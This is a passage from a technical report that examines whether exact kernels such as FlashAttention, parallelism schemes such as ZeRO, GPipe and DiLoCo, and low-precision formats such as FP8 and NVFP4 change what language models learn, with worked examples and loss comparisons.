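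Golden and colleagues then trained a text-to-image model once with each kind of attention. The two sets of weights drifted steadily apart, but no faster than in runs that started from different random weights, and 2 to 5 times less than between 16-bit and 32-bit training. Developers routinely accept both of those differences. So FlashAttention changed the weights, but in a way that normally doesn't affect quality. They measured only the distance between weights and did not test how well the finished models performed.

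Performance tests also show that FlashAttention shortened training but barely changed the model's error. In *FlashAttention*, a small GPT-2 took 9.5 days to train with one widely used implementation, 4.7 days with a better-optimized one and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. All three reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of 18.2. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of a similar model for 50,000 steps. FlashAttention cut the time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger. It lowered the final error by only 0.005 from about 3.8 for the smaller model and by 0.010 from about 3.5 for the larger.

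Rounding can still make a training run fail. For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2 models trained with FlashAttention in BF16 could suddenly fail after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure, then replayed the same data while changing one part of the calculation at a time. Training still failed when they processed each sequence as a single block, which ruled out tiling as the cause. Replacing FlashAttention with standard attention in only the second layer prevented the failure.

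They traced the problem to one quantity in the backward pass. FlashAttention calculates it from the attention output, which the forward pass has already rounded to BF16. The run stayed stable when they used another formula that gives the same number in exact arithmetic but doesn't use the rounded output. The rounding errors were biased in one direction and pushed the weights the same way step after step, so they built up instead of canceling out. A small change to FlashAttention that removed this bias also prevented the failure.

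*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes another troubled run, in which gradients from FlashAttention differed from those of a 32-bit implementation. The two implementations used different number formats as well as different kernels, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

A model can therefore train with one formula and fail to train with another that is mathematically equal. This is an exception to the claim that exact kernels have no effect on learning, but it doesn't make them a source of capability. In these studies, a kernel's rounding errors were either harmless or needed fixing, and none of the studies found that a model learned more because of them.

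### When the exponential is only approximate

FlashAttention-4 makes a different kind of change by approximating the exponential function with a polynomial. Zadouri and colleagues measured the polynomial's largest relative error at 0.009%, about 600 times that of the chip's own exponential unit. But the kernel then rounds the result to BF16, which introduces a much larger error with either method. After rounding, the largest errors are almost the same, at 0.390% with the polynomial and 0.389% with the hardware unit.

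Stashuk and colleagues go further. For attention without a causal mask, they build the 16-bit exponentials directly with a cruder approximation, whose results are 4.4 to 6.9% too high. Most of this error cancels when softmax divides by the total, which is also too high, but the part that varies from score to score remains. In their accuracy tests, the error in the query gradients reached 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for FlashAttention-4. Both kernels passed the tolerance Stashuk and colleagues had set, but the team acknowledges a "measurable precision cost". They ran these tests on random numbers, so the results don't show whether a model would learn equally well over a full training run.

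### What exact kernels make affordable

FlashAttention makes longer contexts affordable because it never stores the N × N matrices. Its memory use therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. *FlashAttention* used the savings to train the small GPT-2 on longer passages:

| Implementation | Context length (tokens) | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, the better-optimized baseline | 1,024 | 4.7 days | 18.2 |
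| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 2.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 2,048 | 3.0 days | 17.6 |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 3.6 days | 17.5 |

The second row shows only a gain in speed. In the last row, the developers gave up some of that speed for a longer context, which made the model better, and it still trains faster than the baseline. Standard attention would have produced the same improvement with more time and memory.

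The extra length improved results on some tasks. In Path-X, a benchmark for long inputs, a model receives the pixels of a 128 × 128 image one at a time and must decide whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than guessing, but one using FlashAttention got 61.4% right. In classifying cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens of each document to 80.7 with 8,192.

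FlashAttention also weakened the case for some rival designs. Researchers had earlier proposed many forms of approximate attention that needed fewer operations for long texts, but many ran no faster in practice because they still spent their time moving data. On a set of long-text benchmarks, FlashAttention ran 2.4 times as fast as standard attention and scored 59.8 on average. Linformer, one of the approximate methods, ran 2.5 times as fast but scored 54.9. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, likewise finds that exact attention became competitive with approximations in speed. Some approximations remained faster at very long lengths.

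Sara Hooker (2020) called this kind of selection "the hardware lottery". She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good.

### Architectures designed around a kernel

Sometimes researchers design the architecture and the kernel together. In these cases the model does compute something new, and the kernel makes it fast enough to use.

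Sparse attention lets each token look at only some of the others. The FlashAttention paper presents a sparse version of its method that skips whole blocks of the score matrix, since skipping scattered entries would save little time on a GPU. Hardware limits thus helped determine which tokens the model could compare. The sparse version handled sequences of 65,536 tokens and ran 2.8 times as fast as standard attention on the paper's long-text benchmarks.

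Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed a form of sparse attention that models use from the start of training, so they train with the same attention pattern they later run with. Sanderson and colleagues report that it made the forward pass 9 times faster and the backward pass 6 times faster, and they convert these speedups into a compute-equivalent gain of about 7. They define that gain as a saving in operations, so they give FlashAttention a score of 1 despite its speed. The two scores are hard to compare because the one for sparse attention is based on measured speed and the one for FlashAttention is based on operations. In small experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, models with an earlier form of sparse attention needed more training steps than the baseline to reach the same error.

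Kernels can also limit what a mixture-of-experts model computes. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so they can have far more weights without performing more operations per token. But the number of tokens sent to each expert varies, while fast matrix-multiplication kernels work best on regular shapes. Early systems gave every expert a fixed number of places and either dropped the tokens that didn't fit or wasted work on empty places. *MegaBlocks* (Gale et al., 2022) introduced kernels that handle uneven groups efficiently, so no token had to be dropped.

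State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size memory that the model updates at each token. Earlier versions trained quickly because they applied the same update rule at every token, which allowed a mathematical shortcut. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the rule depend on the token, so the model could keep or discard information according to the input. This improved its predictions but ruled out the shortcut. Gu and Dao made training practical again with a kernel that keeps the expanded memory on the chip and recomputes it in the backward pass, much as FlashAttention does with attention scores. The kernel speeds up the computation, but it is the new update rule that changes what the model learns.

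### Which changes are exact

Whether a change is exact depends on the function before and after it, and "kernel work" covers both kinds:

| Change | Exact? |
|---|---|
| Fusion, scheduling, autotuning, tiling and the running softmax | Yes, though rounding differs |
| FlashAttention-4's polynomial | Yes for practical purposes, since 16-bit rounding hides its error |
| The cruder exponential used by Stashuk and colleagues | No, and its effect on learning is unknown |
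| Longer context made affordable by an exact kernel | The kernel is exact, but the developer trains a different model |
| Sparse attention, mixture-of-experts and Mamba's update rule | No, these are new architectures |
| Faster kernels for an architecture already in use | Yes, if they compute the same function |

The same software can include both exact kernels and kernels that change what a model computes. FlashAttention's sparse version uses the same algorithm as the exact version but skips some blocks, and PyTorch offers exact and sparse attention through the same interface. An inspector could test whether a new kernel is exact by comparing its outputs with those of a slow, high-precision implementation on the same inputs. This test would easily distinguish sparse attention from exact FlashAttention. It would be less useful for the cruder exponential, because someone has to decide how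 much error to allow, and it would not detect the longer contexts or larger models that a developer might train with an exact kernel.

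## Do parallelism schemes change the training algorithm?

A parallelism scheme leaves the training algorithm unchanged when the chips together update the weights at each step exactly as one enormous chip would, given the same data and ignoring rounding. Most schemes that developers use inside a data center meet this condition. Schemes in which groups of chips train separately and merge their weights only occasionally do not, so they are learning algorithms as well as systems work.

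A single H100 would need 80 years for the 10^24 FLOP run from the first section, and it doesn't have enough memory to train the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizer state here is a 32-bit copy of each weight plus two running averages. The total for the run's 17 billion weights is 272 GB, but an H100 has only 80 GB.

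### Five ways to split a run

| Scheme | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | What limits utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and a share of the batch | Gradients, once per step | The slowest chip and the network |
| ZeRO | A share of the batch, the optimizer state and, in its fullest form, the gradients and weights | Gradients and weights | Extra network traffic |
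| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large weight matrix | Partial results, within each layer | The speed of the links between chips |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | The outputs of each block, and their gradients | Chips waiting for work |
| Expert parallelism | Some of a mixture-of-experts model's experts | Tokens, on the way to their experts and back | The network and uneven demand for experts |

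In data parallelism, each chip calculates gradients from its share of the batch, and the chips then average their results. Suppose four training examples give gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for one weight, an average of 5. If one chip handles the first two examples and another handles the last two, their averages are 3 and 7, which again average to 5.

The drawback of data-parallel training is that every chip has to wait for all the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) simulated runs in which each chip fails once a year on average. Even when the system could continue without failed groups of chips, data-parallel training did useful work only 88% of the time with 150,000 chips and 58% with 1.2 million.

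Plain data parallelism also wastes memory, because every chip stores the same optimizer state and calculates the same weight changes. ZeRO has each chip update only a share of the weights, so each chip stores only the optimizer state for its share. In the fullest version, the chips also divide up the gradients and weights, and fetch each layer's weights just before using them. Eight chips could then hold the 272 GB at 34 GB each.

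Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. The example layer from the first section takes 556 microseconds on one H100, or about 70 if eight chips share the work equally. But each chip then has only an eighth of the 67 MB output. If every chip needs all of it for the next operation, receiving the rest takes at least 65 microseconds at 900 GB per second, almost as long as the arithmetic. Developers therefore usually limit tensor parallelism to chips with very fast direct links.

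Expert parallelism places a model's experts on different chips, which leaves the training update unchanged. But a popular expert can keep one chip busy while others sit idle, so developers often add a load-balancing term to the training objective that rewards the model for spreading tokens evenly. This term changes what the model learns.

Large runs combine these schemes. For example, 4,096 chips could hold 64 copies of a model, each divided into 8 pipeline stages, with 8 chips sharing the matrices in each stage.

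### Idle time in a pipeline

If a whole batch moves through a pipeline at once, only one stage can work at a time. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) divides the batch into micro-batches, so the first stage can start on the second micro-batch while the second stage works on the first.

Suppose there are s stages and m micro-batches, and every stage takes one unit of time per micro-batch. The first micro-batch leaves the last stage after s units. The other m − 1 follow one unit apart, so the forward pass takes m + s − 1 units. Each stage works for m of those units and waits for s − 1:

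**idle share = (s − 1) / (m + s − 1)**

The backward pass goes through the stages in reverse and has the same idle share. With eight stages, the formula gives:

| Micro-batches | Calculation | Idle share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / 8 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 7 / 15 | 46.7% |
| 32 | 7 / 39 | 17.9% |
| 176 | 7 / 183 | 3.8% |

The last row matches the settings in *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a language model with 130 billion weights and also gives an idle share of 3.8%. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) and some other papers divide the idle time by the useful time instead of the total. For the same pipeline, this gives a higher figure of (s − 1)/m, or 87.5% with eight stages and eight micro-batches.

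Huang and colleagues found that idle time was negligible when there were at least four times as many micro-batches as stages, although the formula gives nearly 20% for long pipelines at that ratio. They attribute the difference partly to the fact that chips can recompute discarded intermediate results while they wait.

Engineers can also reduce the idle time by giving each chip several smaller blocks of layers from different parts of the model. According to *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), using c blocks per chip divides the idle time by c but multiplies communication by c. With eight stages, 32 micro-batches and four blocks per chip, idle time falls from 22% to 5.5% of useful time.

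### Which schemes are exact

In GPipe, all the micro-batches in a batch use the same weights, and the chips apply the combined gradients only at the end of the batch, so the number of stages doesn't affect the update. Huang and colleagues mention batch normalization, an operation common in image models, as the one exception. It rescales numbers using averages over the examples it sees, so its result depends on the size of the micro-batches.

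PipeDream, another pipeline system, avoided the wait at the end of each batch by updating weights asynchronously, as *Enabling Large Batch Size Training for DNN Models Beyond the Memory Limit* (2021) describes. The chips may then apply a gradient to weights that have changed since it was computed. Of the two systems, only GPipe computes the same update as a single chip would.

Developing ZeRO took unusually few operations because it is exact. Its developers knew that the resulting model would be mathematically identical, so they only had to run a few training steps to test speed and memory use. Barnett estimates that the experiments used hardware capable of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, roughly 50 H100s, but a negligible total number of operations.

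A recent reproduction of an entire model also suggests that how developers distribute a training run has little effect on what the model learns. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) used Google's chips and software to retrain a model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained with PyTorch on GPUs. They report that the new model matched the original on held-out tests.

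Exact schemes can still affect learning through the choice of batch size. Adding data-parallel chips leaves each with less work unless the batch grows, and pipelines need many micro-batches to keep their chips busy. But a larger batch means fewer weight updates for the same amount of data. Past a certain size, this makes the model worse, which limits how many chips developers can usefully add this way.

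### Exact schemes make larger models trainable

By operation count, an exact parallelism scheme scores 1x, like FlashAttention. This measure assumes that the developer could have trained the same model without the scheme, which is often false. Huang and colleagues measured the largest transformer they could train on Google chips with 16 GB of memory each:

| Setup | Largest model |
|---|---|
| One chip, without GPipe | 282 million weights |
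| One chip, with GPipe's recomputation | 786 million weights |
| 128 chips, with GPipe | 83.9 billion weights |

The gain from the first row to the last is 298-fold. Huang and colleagues also trained a translation model with 6 billion weights, spread over 16 chips, that outperformed separate models for 100 language pairs. The improvement came from a larger model and training on many languages together. GPipe did not change the model's function or its learning rule, but the model would not have fit on the chips without some way of dividing it.

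### How DiLoCo changes the update

Data-parallel chips have to exchange gradients at every step, which requires a fast network. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), introduced by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, relaxes this requirement. Several copies of the model each train on different data, often for 30 to 500 steps, before they synchronize. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists such distributed training and algorithmic progress as separate developments that could weaken training limits.

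A model with a single weight shows why this changes the result. Suppose half the data gives a gradient of 2w and the other half gives w − 8. The weight starts at 4, and each step subtracts half the gradient. In synchronous training, both halves contribute to every step. In local training, replicas A and B each use one half and average their weights at the end:

| Steps taken | Synchronous weight | Replica A | Replica B | Average of A and B |
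|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

After one step, the two methods give the same result. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) states this as a general rule for plain gradient descent with equal batches and simple averaging. At the second step, A and B calculate their gradients at different weights, so their average no longer matches the synchronous result. The best weight for all the data is 2.67, and in this example local training ends up further from it than synchronous training does.

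DiLoCo also replaces simple averaging with a second optimizer. If θ is the shared set of weights at the last synchronization and θ₁ to θ_M are the weights of the M replicas now, DiLoCo calculates:

**Δ = θ − (θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M**

It treats Δ as a gradient and passes it to an "outer" optimizer, which has its own learning rate (the size of its steps) and momentum (a running average of earlier changes). All replicas then continue from the new shared weights.

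Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, write that DiLoCo "fundamentally alters training dynamics". Their clearest evidence comes from using DiLoCo with one replica. This saves no communication, since there is nothing to merge, but the outer optimizer still acts every 30 steps. At every size they tested, the resulting model had slightly lower error than one from ordinary training, and this improvement must come from the learning rule.

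### The loss penalty

Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training on the same number of tokens. The table shows the final error (loss) of the data-parallel model and how far DiLoCo's was above or below it:

| Model size (weights) | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
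| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

These small percentage differences in loss correspond to larger differences in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In Charles and colleagues' fit for data-parallel training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of weights. They increased the number of tokens in proportion to N, so compute grows with N². By that formula, data-parallel training would need about 8% more compute to match DiLoCo's one-replica result at 2.4 billion weights, which gives DiLoCo a score of about 1.08x by operation count. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's extra loss is equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the compute, so it scores about 0.8x, while exact schemes always score 1x.

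The penalty shrank steadily as models grew to 2.4 billion weights, and Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale. The 10-billion-weight model supports this only weakly. With four replicas, its penalty was 0.29%, compared with 0.18% for a 4-billion-weight model. However, the team predicted the settings for both models instead of tuning them, and differences this small could also be noise.

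Other experiments found larger penalties. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), DiLoCo's loss on a small mixture-of-experts model was 2.803, compared with 2.739 for synchronous training. SparseLoCo, a variant that sends only a small part of each update, almost matched synchronous training at 2.741. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), synchronizing two machines every 128 steps raised perplexity from 34.1 to 35.4, and synchronizing every 512 steps raised it to 36.4. But with four machines synchronizing every 128 steps, DiLoCo did better than synchronous training.

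Newer variants let replicas continue training while updates are in transit. *LACCO* (2026) classifies several, including Streaming DiLoCo, as using stale updates, and leaves open whether they are guaranteed to converge. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also removed the requirement that all groups of chips take part in each merge. Their model, with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training. With simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, their system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism, and the scores barely changed.

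One of their experiments shows how a scheduling rule can affect learning. They trained a smaller model on eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds and varied how long each merge waited for the slower groups:

| Rule for merging | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
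| Wait briefly for others to join | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The second rule kept every chip busy but produced a much worse model. In an exact scheme, a scheduling change couldn't have done this.

Google DeepMind (2026) also used the system to train a model with 12 billion weights across four U.S. regions. It reports that Gemma 4 models trained this way matched conventionally trained ones on benchmarks. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cautions that most earlier comparisons measured only error in predicting text, so they don't show how well DiLoCo models perform after fine-tuning. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team says its method doesn't hinder later training stages.

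### Covenant-72B, a run that used both kinds

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that combined exact and inexact schemes to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Up to 20 participants contributed at any one time, most with eight B200s, so the run used far fewer chips than the thousands in a frontier run. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest collaborative run of its kind, although *DiLoCoX* (2025) had already proposed a low-communication system for models above 100 billion weights.

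The chips in each participant's machine divided the weights, gradients and optimizer state as in ZeRO, which is exact. Between participants, the run used SparseLoCo, so each replica took 30 steps before synchronizing. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. The chips were therefore training 94.5% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how close they came to their peak speed.

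The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the model scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and used different training data, so comparing these scores doesn't measure the penalty from SparseLoCo alone. Nobody trained the same 72-billion-weight model synchronously for comparison because that would have cost too much.

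Late in the run, the loss stopped improving. Lidin and colleagues helped it fall again by lowering the outer learning rate, a setting synchronous training does not have, from 1 to 0.65.

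## Does lower numerical precision change what a network learns?

Training in fewer bits changes only the rounding, not the model's formulas, so it would count as exact by the definition used for kernels. But the rounding is far coarser. Converting a number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%, while converting it to a 4-bit format can change it by 20% or more. Only experiments can show whether a model still learns the same thing, which could mean that it ends up with identical weights, reaches an equal loss (error in predicting text), or behaves equally well in use.

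### How each format spends its bits

Besides its sign bit, a floating-point number has exponent bits, which pick a power of two, and fraction bits, which pick a point between that power and the next. With two fraction bits, the available numbers from 4 up to 8 are 4, 5, 6 and 7. With one, they are 4 and 6. More exponent bits therefore extend the range, and more fraction bits reduce the rounding error:

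| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.4% |
| FP8, version E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 11% |
| FP8, version E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

The last column leaves out numbers very close to zero, where the relative error is larger. FP16 and BF16 take up the same space, but FP16 is eight times as precise and BF16 has a much wider range.

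FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Most of a model's weights are small enough to round to zero, so the software first divides each small block of numbers by a shared scale. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two formats that do this. In MXFP4, an open standard, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In NVIDIA's own NVFP4, 16 numbers share an FP8 scale, which can take values between powers of two, and the whole matrix shares one FP32 scale. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

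### Rounding with a shared scale

Suppose a block contains 3.3, 2.1, −1.2 and 0.2 (real blocks are longer). Ideally the scale would turn the largest number into 6, the top of FP4's range, which requires a scale of 3.3 / 6 = 0.55. MXFP4 has to choose between 0.5 and 1. Dividing by 0.5 would give 6.6, which is out of range, so the software normally rounds the scale up to 1. NVFP4 can use 0.5625, the nearest FP8 value. Leaving out the matrix-wide scale, the results are:

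| Original | MXFP4 stores | Value used | NVFP4 stores | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.375 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |
| −1.2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.125 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.281 |

The average error is 0.2 in MXFP4 and about 0.1 in NVFP4. MXFP4 never uses the values 4 and 6 here, because its scale is almost twice as large as it needs to be.

In either format, one outlier can reduce the precision of the other numbers in its block. If the block also contained 48, the scale would have to be 8, and every number smaller than 2 would round to zero.

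### How low-precision training stays stable

In NVIDIA's 4-bit method, only the matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers use FP4. Attention, normalization and the optimizer stay in BF16 or FP32.

The optimizer updates a 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights, because training consists of many tiny changes that lower precision can round away. A thousand updates of 0.001 would leave a BF16 weight of 1 unchanged, since each sum rounds back to 1, while an FP32 weight would reach 2. The 4-bit weights are temporary copies the software makes from the master weights for each multiplication.

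Loss scaling solves a similar problem in FP16, which rounds a gradient of 0.00000001 to zero. The software multiplies the loss by a large number, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. This makes every gradient 1,024 times as large, which keeps small ones from rounding to zero. The software then divides the gradients by 1,024 before updating the master weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, list loss scaling among the early methods that made training below 32 bits workable. BF16 rarely needs loss scaling because its range matches FP32's.

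FP8 and FP4 have even less range, so one scale for the whole backward pass isn't enough. DeepSeek-V3 used a separate scale for every 128 activations (the numbers passing between layers) and for every 128 × 128 block of weights, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 also moved running sums to FP32 after every 128 products, because Tensor Cores in H100-generation GPUs add FP8 products with limited precision.

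Ordinary rounding can introduce a bias. In the MXFP4 example, 0.2 always becomes 0, so a gradient that stayed at 0.2 would have no effect. Stochastic rounding turns 0.2 into 0.5 with 40% probability and into 0 otherwise, which averages 0.2. Each number is less accurate, but the errors no longer push the weights in one direction, as rounding errors did in the FlashAttention failure that Qiu and Yao traced. NVIDIA found stochastic rounding essential for gradients in a model with 12 billion weights. In a smaller model, applying it to weights or activations made training fail.

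NVIDIA uses two further methods:

- A random Hadamard transform spreads outliers across a block by adding and subtracting its numbers in fixed combinations. For example, it can turn 48, 0, 0, 0 into 24, 24, 24, 24. The software transforms both matrices in a multiplication, and the transforms cancel in the product.
- Weights share scales in 16 × 16 squares. The backward pass uses the weight matrix turned on its side, so with ordinary blocks the same weight could round to different values in the two passes. The gradient would then belong to a slightly different function from the one the model had computed.

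Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, later got a lower loss with ordinary blocks by rounding the already rounded weights again for the backward pass, so the square blocks are not essential. Keeping some layers in higher precision seems to matter more. NVIDIA's models failed to train with every linear layer in FP4, and the company recommends keeping about 15% of these layers, mostly at the end of the network, in BF16. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), which studies 4-bit training on Huawei's chips, also describes training as unstable when MXFP4 is applied to every matrix multiplication without such measures.

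*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) removed these methods one at a time from a recipe that also included its own treatment of outliers. With the full recipe, loss was 0.59% above the baseline. The gap rose to 0.66% without stochastic rounding, 0.73% without Hadamard transforms, 0.75% without square blocks and 0.91% with the last four layers in FP4 as well.

Wang and colleagues added a method that changes the training algorithm by overwriting some of the weights that the optimizer has calculated, which a faster kernel never does. It targets weights whose 4-bit copies flip back and forth while their master copies barely move. For example, if a master weight moves from 2.49 to 2.51 at a scale of 1, its 4-bit copy jumps from 2 to 3. Every 200 steps, the software finds weights whose 4-bit copies have moved more than four times as far as their master copies, and sets those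 master copies to the current 4-bit values. This halved the gap to BF16.

### The loss gap in large runs

DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, was the first large open model trained in FP8, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Before the main run, DeepSeek trained smaller models in both FP8 and BF16, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the difference in loss below 0.25%. NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 for two much longer runs: 25 trillion tokens for the 120 billion weights of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and 20 trillion for the 550 billion weights of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The table gives the loss gaps from the main comparisons:

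| Source and model size | Format | Tokens | Baseline | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 16 and 230 billion | FP8 | about 1 trillion | BF16 | below 0.25% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 12 billion | NVFP4 | 10 trillion | FP8 | below 1% for most of the run, just above 1.5% at the end |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 550 billion | NVFP4 | 20 trillion | Short BF16 continuations | below 0.4% on average |
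| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion (mixture of experts) | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 0.81% |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 billion (mixture of experts) | MXFP4 | 2 billion | BF16 | 0.2% |

The Ultra figure probably understates the gap. NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, instead of training a second 550-billion-weight model in BF16 from the start. Earlier experiments suggest that such a switch recovers most of the lost accuracy, but a copy that spent trillions of tokens in NVFP4 may not fully catch up with a model trained entirely in BF16. The result from Wang and colleagues comes from a very short run on chips without 4-bit circuits. Their software rounded the numbers to 4 bits and then multiplied them in higher precision, which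 reproduces the rounding errors of 4-bit training but not its speed.

In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, the gap widened when the learning rate fell near the end of training. Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap. Most of the gap came from the forward pass. Switching only that pass reduced it from 1.5% to 0.5% and put about 6% of total computation in higher precision.

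These differences in loss again correspond to larger percentage differences in compute. By Charles and colleagues' fit for data-parallel training, a 1% higher loss is equivalent to about 19% less compute. By operation count, 4-bit training therefore scores roughly 0.8x in the experiments by Agrusa and colleagues and 0.9x for Ultra, while DeepSeek's FP8 method scores at least 0.95x. These scores count a 4-bit multiplication as one operation, which a legal limit might not do. The conversion is rough because the fit comes from different models, but a direct measurement also shows that closing a small gap in loss can take much more training. After a trillion tokens, an 8-billion-weight NVIDIA model had a loss about 1.5% higher when trained in NVFP4 than in BF16, and 2.5% higher when trained in MXFP4. The MXFP4 version needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one.

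The gain in speed has to outweigh this loss. NVIDIA's GB200 multiplies FP4 numbers four times as fast as BF16 numbers, and the GB300 six times as fast. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made training a 4-billion-weight model only about 20% faster overall. With a 1% loss gap, that speedup would leave the developer no better off. Matrix multiplication takes up a larger share of the training time for larger models, so they should gain more.

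### Lower precision as a smaller model

The first widely cited formula for these effects came from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, who proposed treating a model trained in fewer bits as if it had fewer weights. They started from the same kind of scaling law that Ho and colleagues used to measure algorithmic progress. For the precision of the weights alone, their version is:

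**L = E + A/(N × f(P))^α + B/D^β, where f(P) = 1 − e^(−P/γ)**

P is the number of bits, and γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to precision. N × f(P) is the "effective parameter count". If γ were 3, for example, f would be 0.995 at 16 bits, 0.93 at 8 and 0.74 at 4, so a model with 10 billion 4-bit weights would reach the same loss as a 7.4-billion-weight model in full precision. Activations have their own similar factor.

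In this account, low precision speeds up training but reduces the model's capacity, and a developer can make up for the loss of capacity by training a larger model. Kumar and colleagues concluded that about 7 or 8 bits gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They tested models with at most 1.7 billion weights on at most 26 billion tokens, far less than the runs above used.

Later papers kept the idea of an effective size but calculated it differently. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses a factor that levels off as bits increase. *QuEST* (2025) instead fits a separate factor for each precision and rounding method, because a better method preserves more capacity at the same number of bits. With QuEST's method, training was stable even with 1-bit weights and activations, and the best tradeoff moved to about 4 bits. The optimum that Kumar and colleagues found therefore depended partly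 on the rounding methods of 2024.

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the original formula fit poorly at low precision, and added exponent bits, fraction bits and block size as variables. Results from MXFP4 and NVFP4 support this correction, because the two formats use the same sixteen codes but one needed 36% more data than the other. The same paper finds that training on more data at low precision eventually makes a model worse, though this happens later with larger models and smaller blocks. Agrusa and colleagues describe another refinement, from a method called Quartet, in which rounding errors in the forward pass act like a loss of weights and biased gradients act like a loss of training data. All of these formulas are fitted to experiments. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) calls the understanding of low-precision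 scaling "predominantly empirical" and begins to develop a theory using much simpler models.

### Failures that appear late

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) judged the FP8 methods of the time too unstable for training language models. The training of DeepSeek-V3 soon showed that FP8 could work, but the paper's warning that some problems appear only after hundreds of billions of tokens of training has held up.

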